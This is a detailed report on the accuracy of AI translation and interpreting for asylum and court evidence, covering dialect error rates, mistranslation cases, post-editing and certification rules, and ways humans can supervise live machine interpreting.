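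All of these tests used polished documents, but an asylum file may contain a handwritten letter or threats typed on a phone, in dialect and with improvised spelling. The closest evidence on that kind of text comes from a 911 centre in Ohio, where software translated incoming text messages in 55 languages. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit there in September 2025. Two colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali tried the software with phrases from real messages. In Arabic, it could handle only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, which people rarely use for texting. It recognised Nepali only in Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The supplier had given the centre no evaluation data.

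The trial was short and produced no error rate, but it is still a good reason to distrust a supplier's list of supported languages.

### Dialects and low-resource languages

"Arabic" on an interpreter request can mean any of more than two dozen varieties, and speakers of one may struggle to understand another. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha et al., 2026) reports on a competition in which research teams ran their systems on Arabic dialect speech in July 2026. For one task, the organisers degraded the sound to imitate a very poor connection. The best of the nine entries made about 43 word errors per 100 words spoken.

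That figure somewhat overstates the misunderstanding, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and a correct word can count as an error. The sound was also worse than on a normal phone line. But a translation program can't produce a good translation from a transcript with this many mistakes.

Another task was to identify the dialect. The organisers' system got 81% right on recordings like those it had trained on and 29% on unfamiliar ones, where the best competitor got 56%. If developers use the dialect label to choose a speech recognition model, a wrong label means the claimant's answers are transcribed by the wrong model.

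The gap also appears in written dialect. *Rosetta at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system for translating dialogue and measures how much its output overlaps with a human translation. It scored 33 for Jordanian Arabic, 26 for Tunisian and 12 for Mauritanian. These scores aren't percentages of correct sentences, and they are only roughly comparable across dialects. Still, an agency that tested the system on Jordanian Arabic and then used it for a Mauritanian speaker would be badly misled about how well it translates.

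For many other languages, researchers lack enough data even to test AI translation. IWSLT, a yearly conference and competition on speech translation, covers ten language pairs in its 2026 low-resource task. In a second track, the organizers ask people to contribute recordings, because most of the world's languages have little or no translated speech.

### Two older tests

Two results come up constantly in this debate, and both are now history.

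The World Health Organization's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025) describes a test of an AI product called Wordly on 18 speeches from WHO's May 2024 assembly, three in each of its six official languages. Wordly interpreted each speech into the other five languages, producing 90 interpretations. WHO's language staff, with help from two current or former interpreting teachers, marked every segment of one or two sentences as good, poor or unacceptable. The average score was 46%, and only one interpretation, from English into French, reached the pass mark of 75%.

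The American Translators Association used this result in June 2025 to argue against Wisconsin's plans for AI in court. It is weaker evidence than it looks, for reasons besides the age of the software. WHO deliberately chose speeches with heavy accents, figures, acronyms and names, and half of them were very fast. The department that employs WHO's interpreters ran the test. No human interpreter took it, so we can't tell how many would have passed. The test also covered only one product, and Ding found a very large gap between the best and worst products.

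The second is a 2021 study by Taira and colleagues, which tested Google Translate on hospital discharge instructions. Spulak reproduces its figures, which show 94% accuracy in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 83% in Korean, 82% in Chinese, 68% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. These figures are too old to quote as current accuracy rates. The ranking probably still roughly holds, because far more text is available to learn from in Spanish than in Armenian, but that is a guess until somebody repeats the study.

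### What the errors look like

An average score is little help to a lawyer who wants to know what to look for. These are common kinds of error, each with an example from real output:

- Reversed negation. In Ding's interview, Amodei said "thank you for having me" and the journalist replied "Not at all". The best product merged the two into a sentence of thanks for *not* having him there in person.
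- Omission. Wordly sometimes ran more than 30 seconds behind the speaker, and as a result it didn't always interpret the last sentences of a speech.
- Invented content. One product misrecognised "engineering leads" as "engineering leaks". It then produced a Chinese sentence about a leak of engineering information at Amodei's company, and added a question about who had done it.
- Wrong gender or pronoun. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech with a word for female nurses.
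- Wrong name, number or date. Amodei described the progress of AI as a constant "march", and four of the five products translated this as the month of March. Wordly turned a fall in maternal deaths "by about 70%" into a fall "to about 70%".

The example about the nurses comes from a collection by Zouhar and colleagues of 3,456 texts and recordings in 109 languages. Contributors chose items that leading models fail on, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen, but it does show that strong models in 2026 still make them in short, simple sentences. Pronouns are a particular risk in Spanish, where speakers usually leave them out. Spulak notes that software tends to fill the gap with "he", which could change an attacker's sex in a claimant's statement.

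It is harder to measure whether a translation keeps a speaker's hesitation. In *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026), four bilingual listeners rated how well English versions of short Spanish remarks kept the speaker's tone, feeling and intent. The best system scored 3.46 out of 5, and the human versions scored 4.59. The systems rarely conveyed hesitancy and tended to sound like someone reading aloud. An interpreter working live would probably score lower than 4.59, because the original speakers recorded the human versions themselves and redid each line until they were happy with it.

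In Ding's test, by contrast, most of the products kept the speaker's fillers and repetitions ("I think, I think, you know") in their written Chinese, and the raters marked this down as poor style. Court interpreters have to keep hesitations in, so part of what Ding recorded as a weakness might be an advantage in court. This doesn't affect the table above, which counts only errors of meaning.

Speech recognition also has trouble with soft or accented speech, according to Spulak. In May 2025, a Microsoft help page for one of the company's speech recognition services listed only two varieties of Spanish, those of Spain and Mexico. A woman from the Guatemalan highlands who speaks Spanish as a second language, quietly and in tears, would be an especially hard case. There seems to be no published test of how distress affects accuracy.

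### Court and asylum cases

Mistranslations by software have affected real cases. The proof is much better for police searches than for asylum.

Two American rulings are the firmest evidence, both described on a professional interpreter's blog in *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026). In one, a Kansas trooper used Google Translate in 2017 to ask Omar Cruz-Zamora whether he could search his car. The Spanish translation was closer to "Can I find the car?". Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In 2018, a federal court ruled that this wasn't valid consent and excluded the evidence.

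In the second case, a Pennsylvania trooper and Vismani Canales Carmenates, a Spanish speaker, communicated at a 2018 traffic stop by passing a phone with Google Translate back and forth. The app left some long answers untranslated and turned another into nonsense about a bear and a suitcase. The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle but didn't use them. An appeals court upheld the exclusion of the evidence in 2021.

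In both cases judges examined the translation and found that it hadn't secured valid consent. But the software is eight or nine years old, and current models would be much less likely to make these particular mistakes.

The same blog also recounts a well-established case of harm from the West Bank. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer with the caption "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. Reports at the time said no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest. Facebook admitted the error and apologised.

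The asylum cases are less certain. The best known comes from *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, a 2023 article by Andrew Deck for the news site Rest of World, which Court and colleagues cite. A US court had rejected a Pashto-speaking woman's asylum claim. She had told interviewers that she went through an event alone, but her written application seemed to say that others were with her. A translator who later reviewed the documents found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we".

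This account is plausible, but it comes from the translator and no court has confirmed the harm. The harm is also unproven in the cases described in a 2023 Guardian article by Johana Bhuiyan, which Spulak cites. In one, a voice translation tool could not process the regional accent of a Brazilian asylum seeker in detention. Advocates supplied these accounts, and nobody can say how the claims would have ended with a good translation.

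Confirmed cases may be rare partly because few people are able to find them, and lawyers may not think to look. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which Polish legal practitioners placed a lot of trust in general-purpose machine translation and showed little awareness of its risks.

### How human interpreters compare

Human interpreters make many mistakes too. In Ding's test, the professionals averaged the equivalent of eight major errors in seven minutes of interview. The eight weakest humans left out an average of nine of the roughly 25 key messages in the second part of the prepared speech. The interpreters were trained and had good sound, but they had no time to prepare, and interpreting a fast speaker simultaneously is harder than interpreting after each answer in an asylum interview.

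The Victorian Supreme Court trial is consistent with this, but we can't calculate an error rate from it because UNSW Sydney doesn't say how many hours of testimony the more than 200 errors came from. The university also quotes Sandra Hale, who researches legal interpreting, as saying that untrained people sometimes do the work and that poor conditions affect even very experienced interpreters. The people who interpret in legal settings may therefore be worse, on average, than the professionals in a study.

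Other comparisons of humans and AI on the same material had mixed results. Ding cites Ioannidis (2026), who found 49 errors by a human interpreter and 28 by an AI system on English speeches put into Greek. Their rates of major errors were similar, at 1.9 per 1,000 words for the human and 1.4 for the AI. However, the AI worked from a written transcript, so it did not have to listen to speech, which is a large part of what makes interpreting difficult. Korybski and colleagues (2026) tested real interpreting products in Polish and English and found that professional interpreters did better than students, who did better than the machines.

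AI translation software leaves out less than human interpreters do, but it distorts more of the meaning. In the first part of Ding's interview, the products averaged 12.8 major distortions and 0.8 major omissions, while the humans averaged 4.0 major distortions and 3.1 major omissions. Under pressure, a good interpreter drops less important details to protect the main point.

Ding suggests that distortion is more dangerous than omission, because the listener ends up with false information and no hint that it is false. That seems right for a conference audience, but in an asylum case omissions can be almost as bad. If an interpreter leaves out a death threat at the border screening, and the claimant mentions it again at her hearing through a more careful interpreter, the judge may conclude that she added it later to strengthen her claim. The human pattern of errors is therefore probably safer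 on balance, but by less than the conference tests indicate.

### What nobody has measured

The main gap in this evidence is the asylum interview, which none of the tests above comes close to reproducing. An interview may last for hours, over a telephone line, with a frightened person who may not be speaking her first language. Researchers can't easily fill the gap because the interviews are confidential.

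There is no good figure for human interpreters' error rate in these interviews either, so even an agency that measured the software perfectly would have nothing to compare it to. It would need at least two human baselines, one for qualified interpreters and one for what many claimants use instead, such as a relative who interprets or their own second language. The software might well be less accurate than qualified interpreters but more accurate than these substitutes.

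Scores for word errors, overlap with a reference translation and quality out of ten are also averages over a whole text, but a claim can fail because of an error in a single sentence. An agency instead needs to know how many critical errors to expect per interview in each language and dialect, and how many of them a qualified checker would catch.

Scoring a one-way speech also leaves it unclear how errors affect a conversation. An officer who hears an odd answer can ask again, so some mistakes will be corrected quickly. Others will get worse, because the officer bases the next question on the mistranslated answer and the confused claimant seems evasive.

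Finally, the tests were run on older software, so their results for Spanish documents probably understate what the best current models can do. There is much less reason to assume this for a Mauritanian or an Ixil speaker on a bad line.

USCIS could close part of this gap fairly cheaply because it already has to record some of its asylum interviews. With suitable consent and security, it could run current software on a sample of those recordings, without any claimant's case depending on the result. Qualified interpreters could then count the critical errors in both the software's version and the original interpreter's.

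## Human review of written translations

Human oversight is most likely to work on written documents, because a translator can compare a machine's draft with the original before any official relies on the English. This comparison protects the claimant, but existing rules require a human signature rather than the comparison itself. There is also little evidence on how many machine errors a careful reviewer still misses.

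### One police report, step by step

Suppose the Ixil speaker from Guatemala went to the police before she fled. She has a two-page report in Spanish, partly typed and partly handwritten, with a stamp and a case number. Her lawyer wants to file it in immigration court.

The software first has to read a photo or scan of the report. If it misreads a handwritten 1 as a 7, the date is wrong before translation starts. The translator needs the paper report or a sharp scan because the extracted text may already contain the error.

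Software drafts the English translation in seconds. A translator then compares it with the Spanish sentence by sentence, preferably reading the Spanish first so that the draft doesn't influence her reading. In Guatemalan criminal cases, *el sindicado* means the accused. Elsewhere, *sindicado* often means a member of a trade union, so the software might write that "the union member" threatened the claimant. Dates also need checking. If a Guatemalan report gives the date of an attack as 03/04/2024, it means 3 April, but an American judge will read it as 4 March, even if the software copied every digit correctly.

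The reviewer corrects errors in the machine-translated draft and translates anything missing from it, such as a stamp or a note in the margin. Where the software has supplied a word for unreadable text, the reviewer replaces it with "illegible".

The translator must not correct errors in a police report. If the officer wrote "31 April", the English translation should keep "31 April" and add a translator's note. If the report and the claimant's statement give different months for the attack, the translator should tell the lawyer and leave the report's date unchanged. It is safer not to give the translation software the claimant's statement as background, since a capable model might change the report's date to match without flagging it.

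A second person who knows both languages then compares the corrected English with the Spanish again, which translators call revision. The last step is proofreading, which means reading only the English to check for typing errors and layout problems.

The translator signs a certificate. Under the Immigration Court Practice Manual's *Documents* chapter, it must be attached to the foreign-language document and give the translator's address and telephone number. The lawyer files a photocopy of the report, and the claimant brings the original to her hearing.

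### Why reading the English isn't enough

A proofreader who reads only the translation has no reason to question a fluent sentence such as "The union member threatened her", even if it mistranslates the Spanish. She may also add mistakes. For example, she might change "31 April" to "30 April" because she assumes it is a typing error.

The reviewer also needs to know some law, because legal terms take their meaning from a particular legal system. In Guatemala, for example, the *Ministerio Público* is the prosecution service, not a government ministry. *Detenido* can mean stopped, held or arrested. If the Spanish text doesn't make clear which is meant, the translator should choose a neutral word like "detained" and tell the lawyer about the ambiguity.

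*AI Literacy for Legal Translation* reports that ISO 20771, the international standard for legal translation, requires formal qualifications in translation, law or a related field, substantial experience of legal translation, and continuing training. These requirements are much stricter than those in the general translation standard or those that US immigration rules set for the person who signs a translation.

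### Full and light post-editing

Translation agencies sell post-editing at two levels. In light post-editing, the translator makes the draft understandable and fixes serious mistakes in meaning, but leaves clumsy wording alone. In full post-editing, she keeps revising until the draft is as good as a human translation.

The distinction made more sense when machine output was obviously clumsy. A modern machine draft from Spanish is usually understandable before anyone edits it, so a translator working quickly may see no reason to check the original. Clients also expect less. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* describes how "good enough" once meant full post-editing, then came to include light post-editing, and increasingly covers raw machine output, even for high-stakes work. A lawyer who orders "post-editing" should therefore ask whether the translator will compare every sentence with the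 original.

Reviewers need to check the meaning of translated asylum evidence as thoroughly as they would in full post-editing, but they need to do little to improve its style. If a police report is badly written, for example, the English translation should be too.

### What the signature certifies

Immigration authorities already require a person to sign translations, but what the signer declares varies. In the US, title 8 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the rule for immigration courts in section 1003.33 (*Translation of documents*) and for USCIS applications in section 103.2(b)(3) (*Submission and adjudication of benefit requests*, 2014). *Immigration Law Editing and Proofreading Services*, a page by the editing company EditFast, quoted the same wording as current in August 2026.

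In Britain, a Home Office minister told Parliament in a written answer that visa applicants must provide the original of any document not in English or Welsh, with a full translation that the decision-maker can verify independently (Tapp, *Visas*, 2026). Clarkslegal's *AI vs Home Office approved Translations*, a solicitor's article, lists the details the translator must add. For asylum appeals, the *Letter Regarding Witness Evidence Requirements in FtTIAC Practice Direction* (2023) from ILPA, the association of immigration lawyers, quotes the rule on witness statements in the tribunal's 2022 practice direction. The First-tier Tribunal (2024) replaced that practice direction in November 2024, so anyone filing now must follow the newer one.

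| Filing | What the translator declares | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| US immigration court | She is competent, and the translation is true and accurate to the best of her abilities | Legible signed certificate, attached to the original, with address and telephone number |
| Application to USCIS | She is competent, and the translation is complete and accurate | Translation of the full document |
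| UK visa application | The translation is accurate | Date, full name, signature and contact details |
| UK asylum tribunal, witness statements (2022 rule) | The translation is accurate | Translator also signs the original statement |

Because requirements differ, a certificate written for USCIS may lack the telephone number that the immigration court requires. Some applicants also face a stricter rule about who may translate. Birmingham City University's *Translated documents* states that, for students applying from inside the UK, the translation must come from a professional translator or company and include their credentials.

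A claimant's own statement can be harder to check than a police report. If she signs a declaration in English but isn't fluent, the US manual requires a certificate that somebody read it to her in a language she understands. There may be no written version in her language, which would leave a later reviewer with nothing to compare the English with. Under the 2022 UK rule, a party relying on a statement in another language had to file both the original and a translation. American lawyers can get the same protection by taking the declaration in the claimant's language and filing it with a certified translation, at least when she and the translator share a written language.

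### Can a translator sign an AI draft?

None of the four rules in the table mentions AI, and the immigration court rule dates from 1994. A chatbot translation does not meet any of them if no translator has certified it. A machine draft that a competent translator has corrected against the original probably meets them, because she is declaring it accurate based on her own comparison.

The US rules require the translator to certify, but a reading that excluded signers who only edited a machine translation would be hard to apply. Translators have long used software that fills in sentences from earlier translations, and nobody can say at what percentage of reused or machine-written text a translator becomes an editor. Whether the signer can vouch for the English is also a more sensible test than who wrote the first draft.

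MIT's *Translations*, the university's guidance on immigration documents, lets people translate their own documents but requires someone else who understands both the original and the translation to certify them. On this view, a bilingual person could certify a machine's draft just as they could a student's. The guidance doesn't bind immigration judges, however.

Human review clearly fails when the person who signs a translation certificate hasn't compared the two texts or can't read one of them. That certificate looks the same as an honest one. The US rules let translators declare their own competence without taking an examination or describing how they worked. An officer who reads only English can confirm that a certificate is present, but not that the translation is accurate.

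Officials would learn more if the agency checked translations itself. The Social Security Administration, which pays US pensions and disability benefits, tells staff not to use translation websites or phone apps for foreign documents. When translations of the same document conflict, a specialist unit makes the final decision. A similar unit for asylum evidence could retranslate a sample of certified documents to find out how often the certificates are wrong.

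### Does the UK rule just add cost?

Clarkslegal argues that AI can now translate routine immigration documents within minutes, often more consistently than an inexperienced human translator. Applicants still pay for a certified translation, perhaps without knowing that the agency used AI and that a person only checked and signed the result. Clarkslegal says they are frequently paying full price "not for the translation itself, but for legal acceptability". It adds that UK rules don't make clear whether AI drafts are acceptable or how to verify them.

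The criticism is right about cases where someone signs a translation without checking it properly. A signature doesn't make a translation more accurate, and an agency that runs a birth certificate through software, glances at the English and charges the full fee has done little for the applicant. However, Clarkslegal gives no error rates or prices, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Its conclusion is also mixed, because it warns that replacing qualified translators with AI could reduce quality.

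The case for the rule depends on the document. A printed birth certificate has perhaps a dozen fields, and a bilingual person can compare all of them in a few minutes, so the fee should be small. A handwritten police report needs a proper review, which costs more but may catch a wrong date. A better rule would require the signer to confirm that she compared the whole translation with the original. This would not burden honest translators, and it would make it harder to sell a signature without a review.

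### Courts that review machine drafts

The Orange County Superior Court in California has combined machine translation with human review on a large enough scale to produce some figures. *AI in court translation* (Runyon, 2025) describes how the court tested other tools and then built its own, the Court Application for Translation, on Microsoft's Azure platform. Staff trained it on court vocabulary and started with Spanish and Vietnamese. Certified translators review and score each output.

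| Reviewers' verdict | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as it was | 80% | 57% |
| Needed minor corrections | 17% | 39% |
| Contained major errors | 3% | 4% |

The languages differ far more in minor corrections than in major errors. Vietnamese drafts would therefore take longer to correct, but a court that skipped the review would run almost the same risk of a major error in Spanish as in Vietnamese. Reviewers have to check every draft because nobody knows beforehand which 3% of drafts contain major errors.

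These percentages count only the errors that reviewers noticed. If a reviewer missed a reversed negation, the translation was recorded as usable. The true rate of major errors is therefore probably higher than the table shows, unless reviewers miss almost nothing or often flag errors that aren't there.

The court began with low-risk material, mainly educational texts and video scripts. It planned to move on to longer documents, including juvenile reports that typically exceed 100 pages. It shouldn't assume that the scores from the first texts will hold for these longer documents. A video script explains a procedure in careful language, whereas a report on a child may quote relatives, describe injuries and refer to several people as "he".

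The Court of Justice of the European Union gives its translators more support. Its page *Efficiency-enhancing measures* describes an editing program that shows the source and the translation side by side. The program can offer earlier translations from a shared database, official terms, and machine suggestions from the EU's own eTranslation system or DeepL Pro. Lawyer-linguists, who combine legal and language skills, verify the suggestions. The Court says machine translation has become indispensable but needs careful monitoring, especially for texts with legal effects.

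Wright (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Legal Translation at the Court of Justice*, cites the Court's growing workload and limited budget as practical reasons for using these tools. Other institutions use such tools too. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* cites a 2023 survey of 474 people at 24 institutions, which put the use of neural machine translation in legal work at about 80%. Institutional translators post-edited selectively, particularly in legally binding texts, rather than correcting whole machine drafts. They relied mainly on databases of earlier translations to check how colleagues had handled a phrase.

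An asylum lawyer can copy the side-by-side layout and the term lists, but not the EU institutions' huge collections of professionally translated legal text, in languages that their own staff know. Even with these resources, a 2022 evaluation by Stefaniak found that eTranslation's handling of legal terms varied a lot across the EU's 24 official languages. The Ixil speaker's lawyer may have one Spanish translator, no earlier translations of Guatemalan police reports, and only days before the filing deadline.

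Reviewing a draft may also change the translator's choices. *Is Artificial Intelligence Capable of Validating Language Policy Choices*, an article on EU legislation, describes translators doing more checking of AI text and raises the problem of who then makes the basic decisions about wording. If the draft says "arrested", the reviewer may check only whether that word is acceptable, though she might have chosen "detained" if she had translated the text herself. Neither word is clearly wrong, so a count of corrections wouldn't show that the software had influenced the evidence.

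### How many errors do reviewers miss?

There seems to be no published figure for the share of critical errors that qualified translators catch when they post-edit asylum documents. Suppose a claimant files 20 translated documents, and 3% of machine drafts contain a major error, as in Orange County's Spanish scores. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one draft contains a major error is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. Using two hypothetical catch rates, a reviewer who catches 90% of the faulty drafts reduces that chance to about 6%, while one who catches 60% reduces it to about 21%.

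Reviewers will probably miss some errors. The American Translators Association warns that machine translations can be misleadingly fluent, and *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. It also cites a 2025 survey of 268 translators who use generative AI, half of whom found its drafts easier to revise than those of older translation software. The drafts may contain fewer errors, or the remaining errors may be harder to notice. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, because it recorded only translators' impressions.

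People without translation training appear to review very little. The same chapter cites a 2025 study of legal professionals in Greece and a 2026 study in Canada. Both found that lawyers regularly used free machine translation and were highly satisfied with it, yet a substantial proportion did little or no post-editing. A lawyer who doesn't compare the translation with the original will miss most of the mistakes, so their satisfaction isn't evidence of accuracy. A law firm should count a lawyer's check as review only if that lawyer is competent in both languages and compared the two texts.

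Time pressure probably causes reviewers to miss more errors, although there is more evidence that the pressure exists than that it has this effect. Clients ask for post-editing because they want faster and cheaper work, but they still expect the quality of a human translation. If an agency halves the fee per word, a translator who needs the same hourly income has to finish in half the time. She can save some of that time by typing less, but she has to save the rest on research and on comparing the translation with the source, which is hard to do carefully at speed.

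Reviewers' skill may also decline. A translator who spends years approving mostly correct drafts gets less practice at translating difficult sentences herself. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* recommends that students learn to translate legal texts from scratch before they use AI to produce whole drafts, and cites research in which students learned more from post-editing once they had some translation experience. Agencies that plan to rely on human review will need people with this training, even if most paid work becomes post-editing.

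An agency could estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch fairly cheaply by having two translators check the same machine drafts without seeing each other's corrections. Suppose the first finds 20 critical errors, the second finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. The first translator caught 15 of the 18 errors the second found, or 83%, which suggests that the drafts contained about 24 critical errors in all (20 × 18 ÷ 15). Together the translators found 23, so they both missed roughly one.

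This estimate is probably optimistic, because if an error reads smoothly enough for one translator to miss it, the other may well miss it too. Planting known errors in some drafts would help, provided they resemble the mistakes current software makes. A plausible wrong meaning for *sindicado* is harder to plant than a swapped date.

Simple software can list every number and date in both texts and flag any that don't match, which would be tedious for a person. It won't flag a date like 03/04/2024 that was copied unchanged, even though it means 3 April in many countries and March 4 to an American reader. Reviewers also have to read the lines without a flag, or they will miss the errors the software misses.

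### How much time does review save?

Orange County reports lower spending on translation and much faster turnaround, but Runyon gives no figures for either. The savings are probably largest on long, repetitive texts in clear print. On a short handwritten report, most of the work is deciphering the original and checking terms, which the translator has to do with or without a draft.

Research on legal post-editing is of limited help with asylum evidence. *Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context* (Killman and Rodríguez-Castro, 2022) compared the quality and time of post-editing machine output with those of translating from scratch, using legal text going from English into Spanish. Evidence for a US asylum claim is translated into English, and translation software has improved much since 2022. A new test on foreign police reports and personal letters would have to include the second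 reviewer's time to avoid overstating the time saved.

Lawyers may save more time by using machine translation to decide what needs a human translator. Spulak's guide for US courts quotes federal advice from 2022 that allows this in very limited emergencies, to get the gist of a text before sending the original to a competent translator. A lawyer with 300 phone messages and a small budget might reasonably go further and sort all of them this way. But if the software mistranslates a threat as a greeting, no translator will read that message. Before discarding any messages, the lawyer should have someone who knows the language and dialect look through the originals, even if the budget covers translating only ten.

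## Human supervision of live machine interpreting

When software interprets a police interview, the officer hears its version at once and bases the next question on it. Anyone supervising the software has a few seconds to notice a mistake, and a correction that comes a minute late may not undo the mistake's effects. Written translation allows more time, because a translator who doubts a sentence in a police report can go back to the Spanish original before the officer sees the English.

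### Why speech is harder to check than text

Suppose a claimant says in Spanish that her brother was not with her when the men came, and the software drops the "not". The officer asks what her brother did. Puzzled, she says he was in the capital that day, and the officer points out that she has just said he was with her. She now has to explain a contradiction caused by the software, and she may really contradict herself if she guesses at what the officer wants to hear. A reviewer who finds the missing "not" a week later can correct that sentence but can't supply the answers to questions the officer never asked.

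Errors in the other direction are even harder to see. If the software mistranslates the officer's question, the claimant honestly answers a different question. The English record then shows the officer's original question followed by an answer that looks evasive.

In subtitling and publishing, people increasingly correct AI drafts before anyone else sees them. Professor Stern, an Australian academic quoted in a Medianet article (2026), says the important thing is having "a human in charge of the final product". In live interpreting, each sentence reaches the listener as soon as the software speaks it, so no one can correct it first. Stern thinks a human interpreter is still essential where accuracy really matters.

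Courts also leave little time for corrections. In oral evidence to the UK Parliament, a researcher described hearings over video links between English courts and prisons. Lawyers don't always pause for the interpreter, so she talks over them or fits fragments into short gaps, and some of the information is lost. A supervisor would also need a pause, but after the machine had spoken, when the lawyer is already starting the next question.

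### Four arrangements

An agency can combine AI with a human interpreter in four main ways. In all of them, the officer and the claimant each understand only one of the two languages.

| Arrangement | Who follows both languages during the interview | Who can stop it over a language error |
|---|---|---|
| A human interprets with AI help on screen | The interpreter | The interpreter |
| AI interprets under live monitoring | The monitor | The monitor, if the agency lets her |
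| AI interprets and a human joins when called | Nobody, until the interpreter joins | The officer or the claimant, who can't see most errors |
| AI interprets and a human checks the recording later | Nobody | Nobody |

*The Loop We Didn't Choose* (Vlachopoulos, 2026), the introduction to a special journal issue on interpreting and AI, classifies such arrangements by the human's role. A human is "in the loop" if they shape the output themselves, "on the loop" if they supervise and occasionally intervene, and "out of the loop" if the software runs alone. These labels are too coarse for an asylum office, because "on the loop" could describe both a live monitor, who would hear a mistake, and an interpreter waiting by the phone, who would not.

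### A human interpreter with AI on screen

Here the interpreter listens and speaks as usual, while software shows a running transcript, a draft translation, or just the names and numbers. *Built to assist, not replace* (Antonyan, 2026), a promotional article, describes one such product, Intercall, which displays live text in both languages on the interpreter's screen. According to the article, more than 3,000 interpreters in 18 countries use it.

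The evidence for these aids is strongest for numbers. Yu and Shao's *Does automatic speech recognition help in consecutive interpreting that involves varying accents* cites a 2018 experiment by Desmet and colleagues in which a screen displayed each number during simultaneous interpreting. Interpreters got 86.5% of the numbers right with the display, up from 56.5% without it. But the experimenters only simulated the speech recognition, and a real system will sometimes display the wrong number.

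Yu and Shao's own experiment is closer to an asylum interview because it used consecutive interpreting. After ten hours of training with the transcription app Otter.ai, 24 graduate students interpreted four English speeches into Chinese, two of them in an unfamiliar accent. Each student had a live transcript for half the speeches. With the transcript, they interpreted more faithfully but spoke more slowly and paused more often. The transcript had no significant effect on overall quality or mental effort.

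This result is better for legal work than the overall score suggests, because a slow, faithful interpretation is preferable to a smooth one that leaves something out. But Yu and Shao found that with unfamiliar accents, students could rely too much on the transcript, and their Chinese got worse. This is a concern for asylum interviews, because speech recognition tends to be least reliable on the accents interpreters most want help with.

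A screen full of text can also make interpreting harder. In a 2019 study that Yu and Shao cite, ten students interpreted with a machine translation in front of them. Five became more accurate, but eight called the text a distraction, and nine had trouble finding the part they needed in whole paragraphs of text. Showing only names, dates and numbers would probably help more.

Live captions are also a poor substitute for preparation. *Automatic live captioning in simultaneous interpreting* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that 27 trainees interpreted better with captions than with no text, and better still with the text of the speech. No one has the text of a claimant's answers in advance, but an asylum office has her application form and written statement, and could give the interpreter both before the interview. The interpreter would then have to be careful to interpret what the claimant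 says, even where it differs from what she wrote.

The arrangement can also fail when other people read the screen. NAJIT's *Let's Test Your Ethics*, an invented scenario for interpreters to discuss, describes a courtroom monitor that shows lawyers and staff an AI transcript with a partial translation. The AI sometimes omits words like "allegedly". In one hearing, its version of a defendant's answer sounds more confrontational than the original, and the judge glances at the screen while the interpreter is still speaking. Her interpretation is accurate, but the judge has two versions and nobody has told him which one counts. A court can avoid this by showing the text only to the interpreter.

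### An interpreter on call

In the third arrangement, the officer and the claimant talk through the software, and an interpreter joins by phone or video if somebody asks. This works for obvious breakdowns, such as when the app can't handle the claimant's dialect and produces nonsense, but not for a missing "not", because the English sounds fine and neither person has a reason to call the interpreter.

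Hlavac, writing for the Australian association AUSIT, wants people to be able to refuse AI interpreting without penalty and to switch to a human interpreter at any time. A claimant may not dare to use that right, because she wants the officer to think well of her and may fear that she will lose the appointment if she asks for a human interpreter.

The software could alert the interpreter automatically, for instance when its confidence score for a word is low or when a second system translates the English back and produces something different. An agency would first have to test how many critical errors trigger the alert. If background noise drowns out the word "no", for example, the recogniser may still give the remaining sentence a high confidence score, and the back-translation will match that sentence.

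The interpreter also arrives without having heard what went wrong. If the error happened 20 minutes earlier, she won't find it unless the officer repeats the questions. An Ixil interpreter will rarely be free at such short notice, and an agency that can get a Spanish interpreter on the line within minutes could usually have booked her for the whole interview.

Vlachopoulos describes research by Platter and Eichmeyer-Hell on speech-to-text services in Germany and Austria. In one broadcast, automatic captions conveyed only 16% of the content, and no human was there to notice the failure.

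### Checking the recording afterwards

A reviewer with a recording can pause, replay a mumbled word, ask a colleague and rest when she is tired. She will probably catch a larger share of the errors than anyone could during the interview, provided the recording includes both languages. But carefully comparing the two languages in a three-hour interview takes more than three hours, so reviewing recordings saves labour only if the agency checks a sample. A sample shows how good the software is, but it doesn't protect the claimants whose interviews are left out.

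The timing of the review matters as much as its quality. If the officer can't decide the claim until the reviewer has finished, he can call the claimant back and repeat the questions affected by errors. That repairs part of the damage, though he may still remember her as having contradicted herself.

Hlavac also allows for corrections at suitable points during the interview. An officer could finish one subject, such as the attack on the house, then pause while an interpreter checks the recording of that part. A mistake would then affect the questions on one subject at most. The interview would take much longer, and the claimant would have to sit through the breaks.

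### Live monitoring

A live monitor has the hardest job of the four. She has to hear the claimant's Spanish, remember it, listen to the machine's English and compare the two. She does the same in the other direction for each of the officer's questions. If she hears a difference, she has to judge whether it matters and, if it does, stop the officer before he goes on and give the correct version herself. When the software interprets simultaneously, she hears both languages at once, with the English several seconds behind the Spanish.

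Only someone able to interpret the interview can monitor a machine interpreting it, so the agency still has to pay for a qualified interpreter. A three-hour interview takes three hours of her time whether she interprets or monitors, and she cannot follow two interviews at once. Monitoring saves labour only where one monitor replaces a team of two interpreters, and asylum interviews usually have only one.

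#### What team interpreting suggests

Monitoring might still be worth paying for if it tired interpreters less. The nearest evidence comes from team interpreting.

In guidelines published in May 2026, NAJIT calls for a team of interpreters in any legal proceeding that may need more than 30 minutes of continuous simultaneous interpreting or 60 minutes of continuous consecutive interpreting. It suggests that the interpreters swap every 15 to 20 minutes. The interpreter who isn't speaking listens to both languages, looks up terms, keeps time and watches the other for signs of fatigue.

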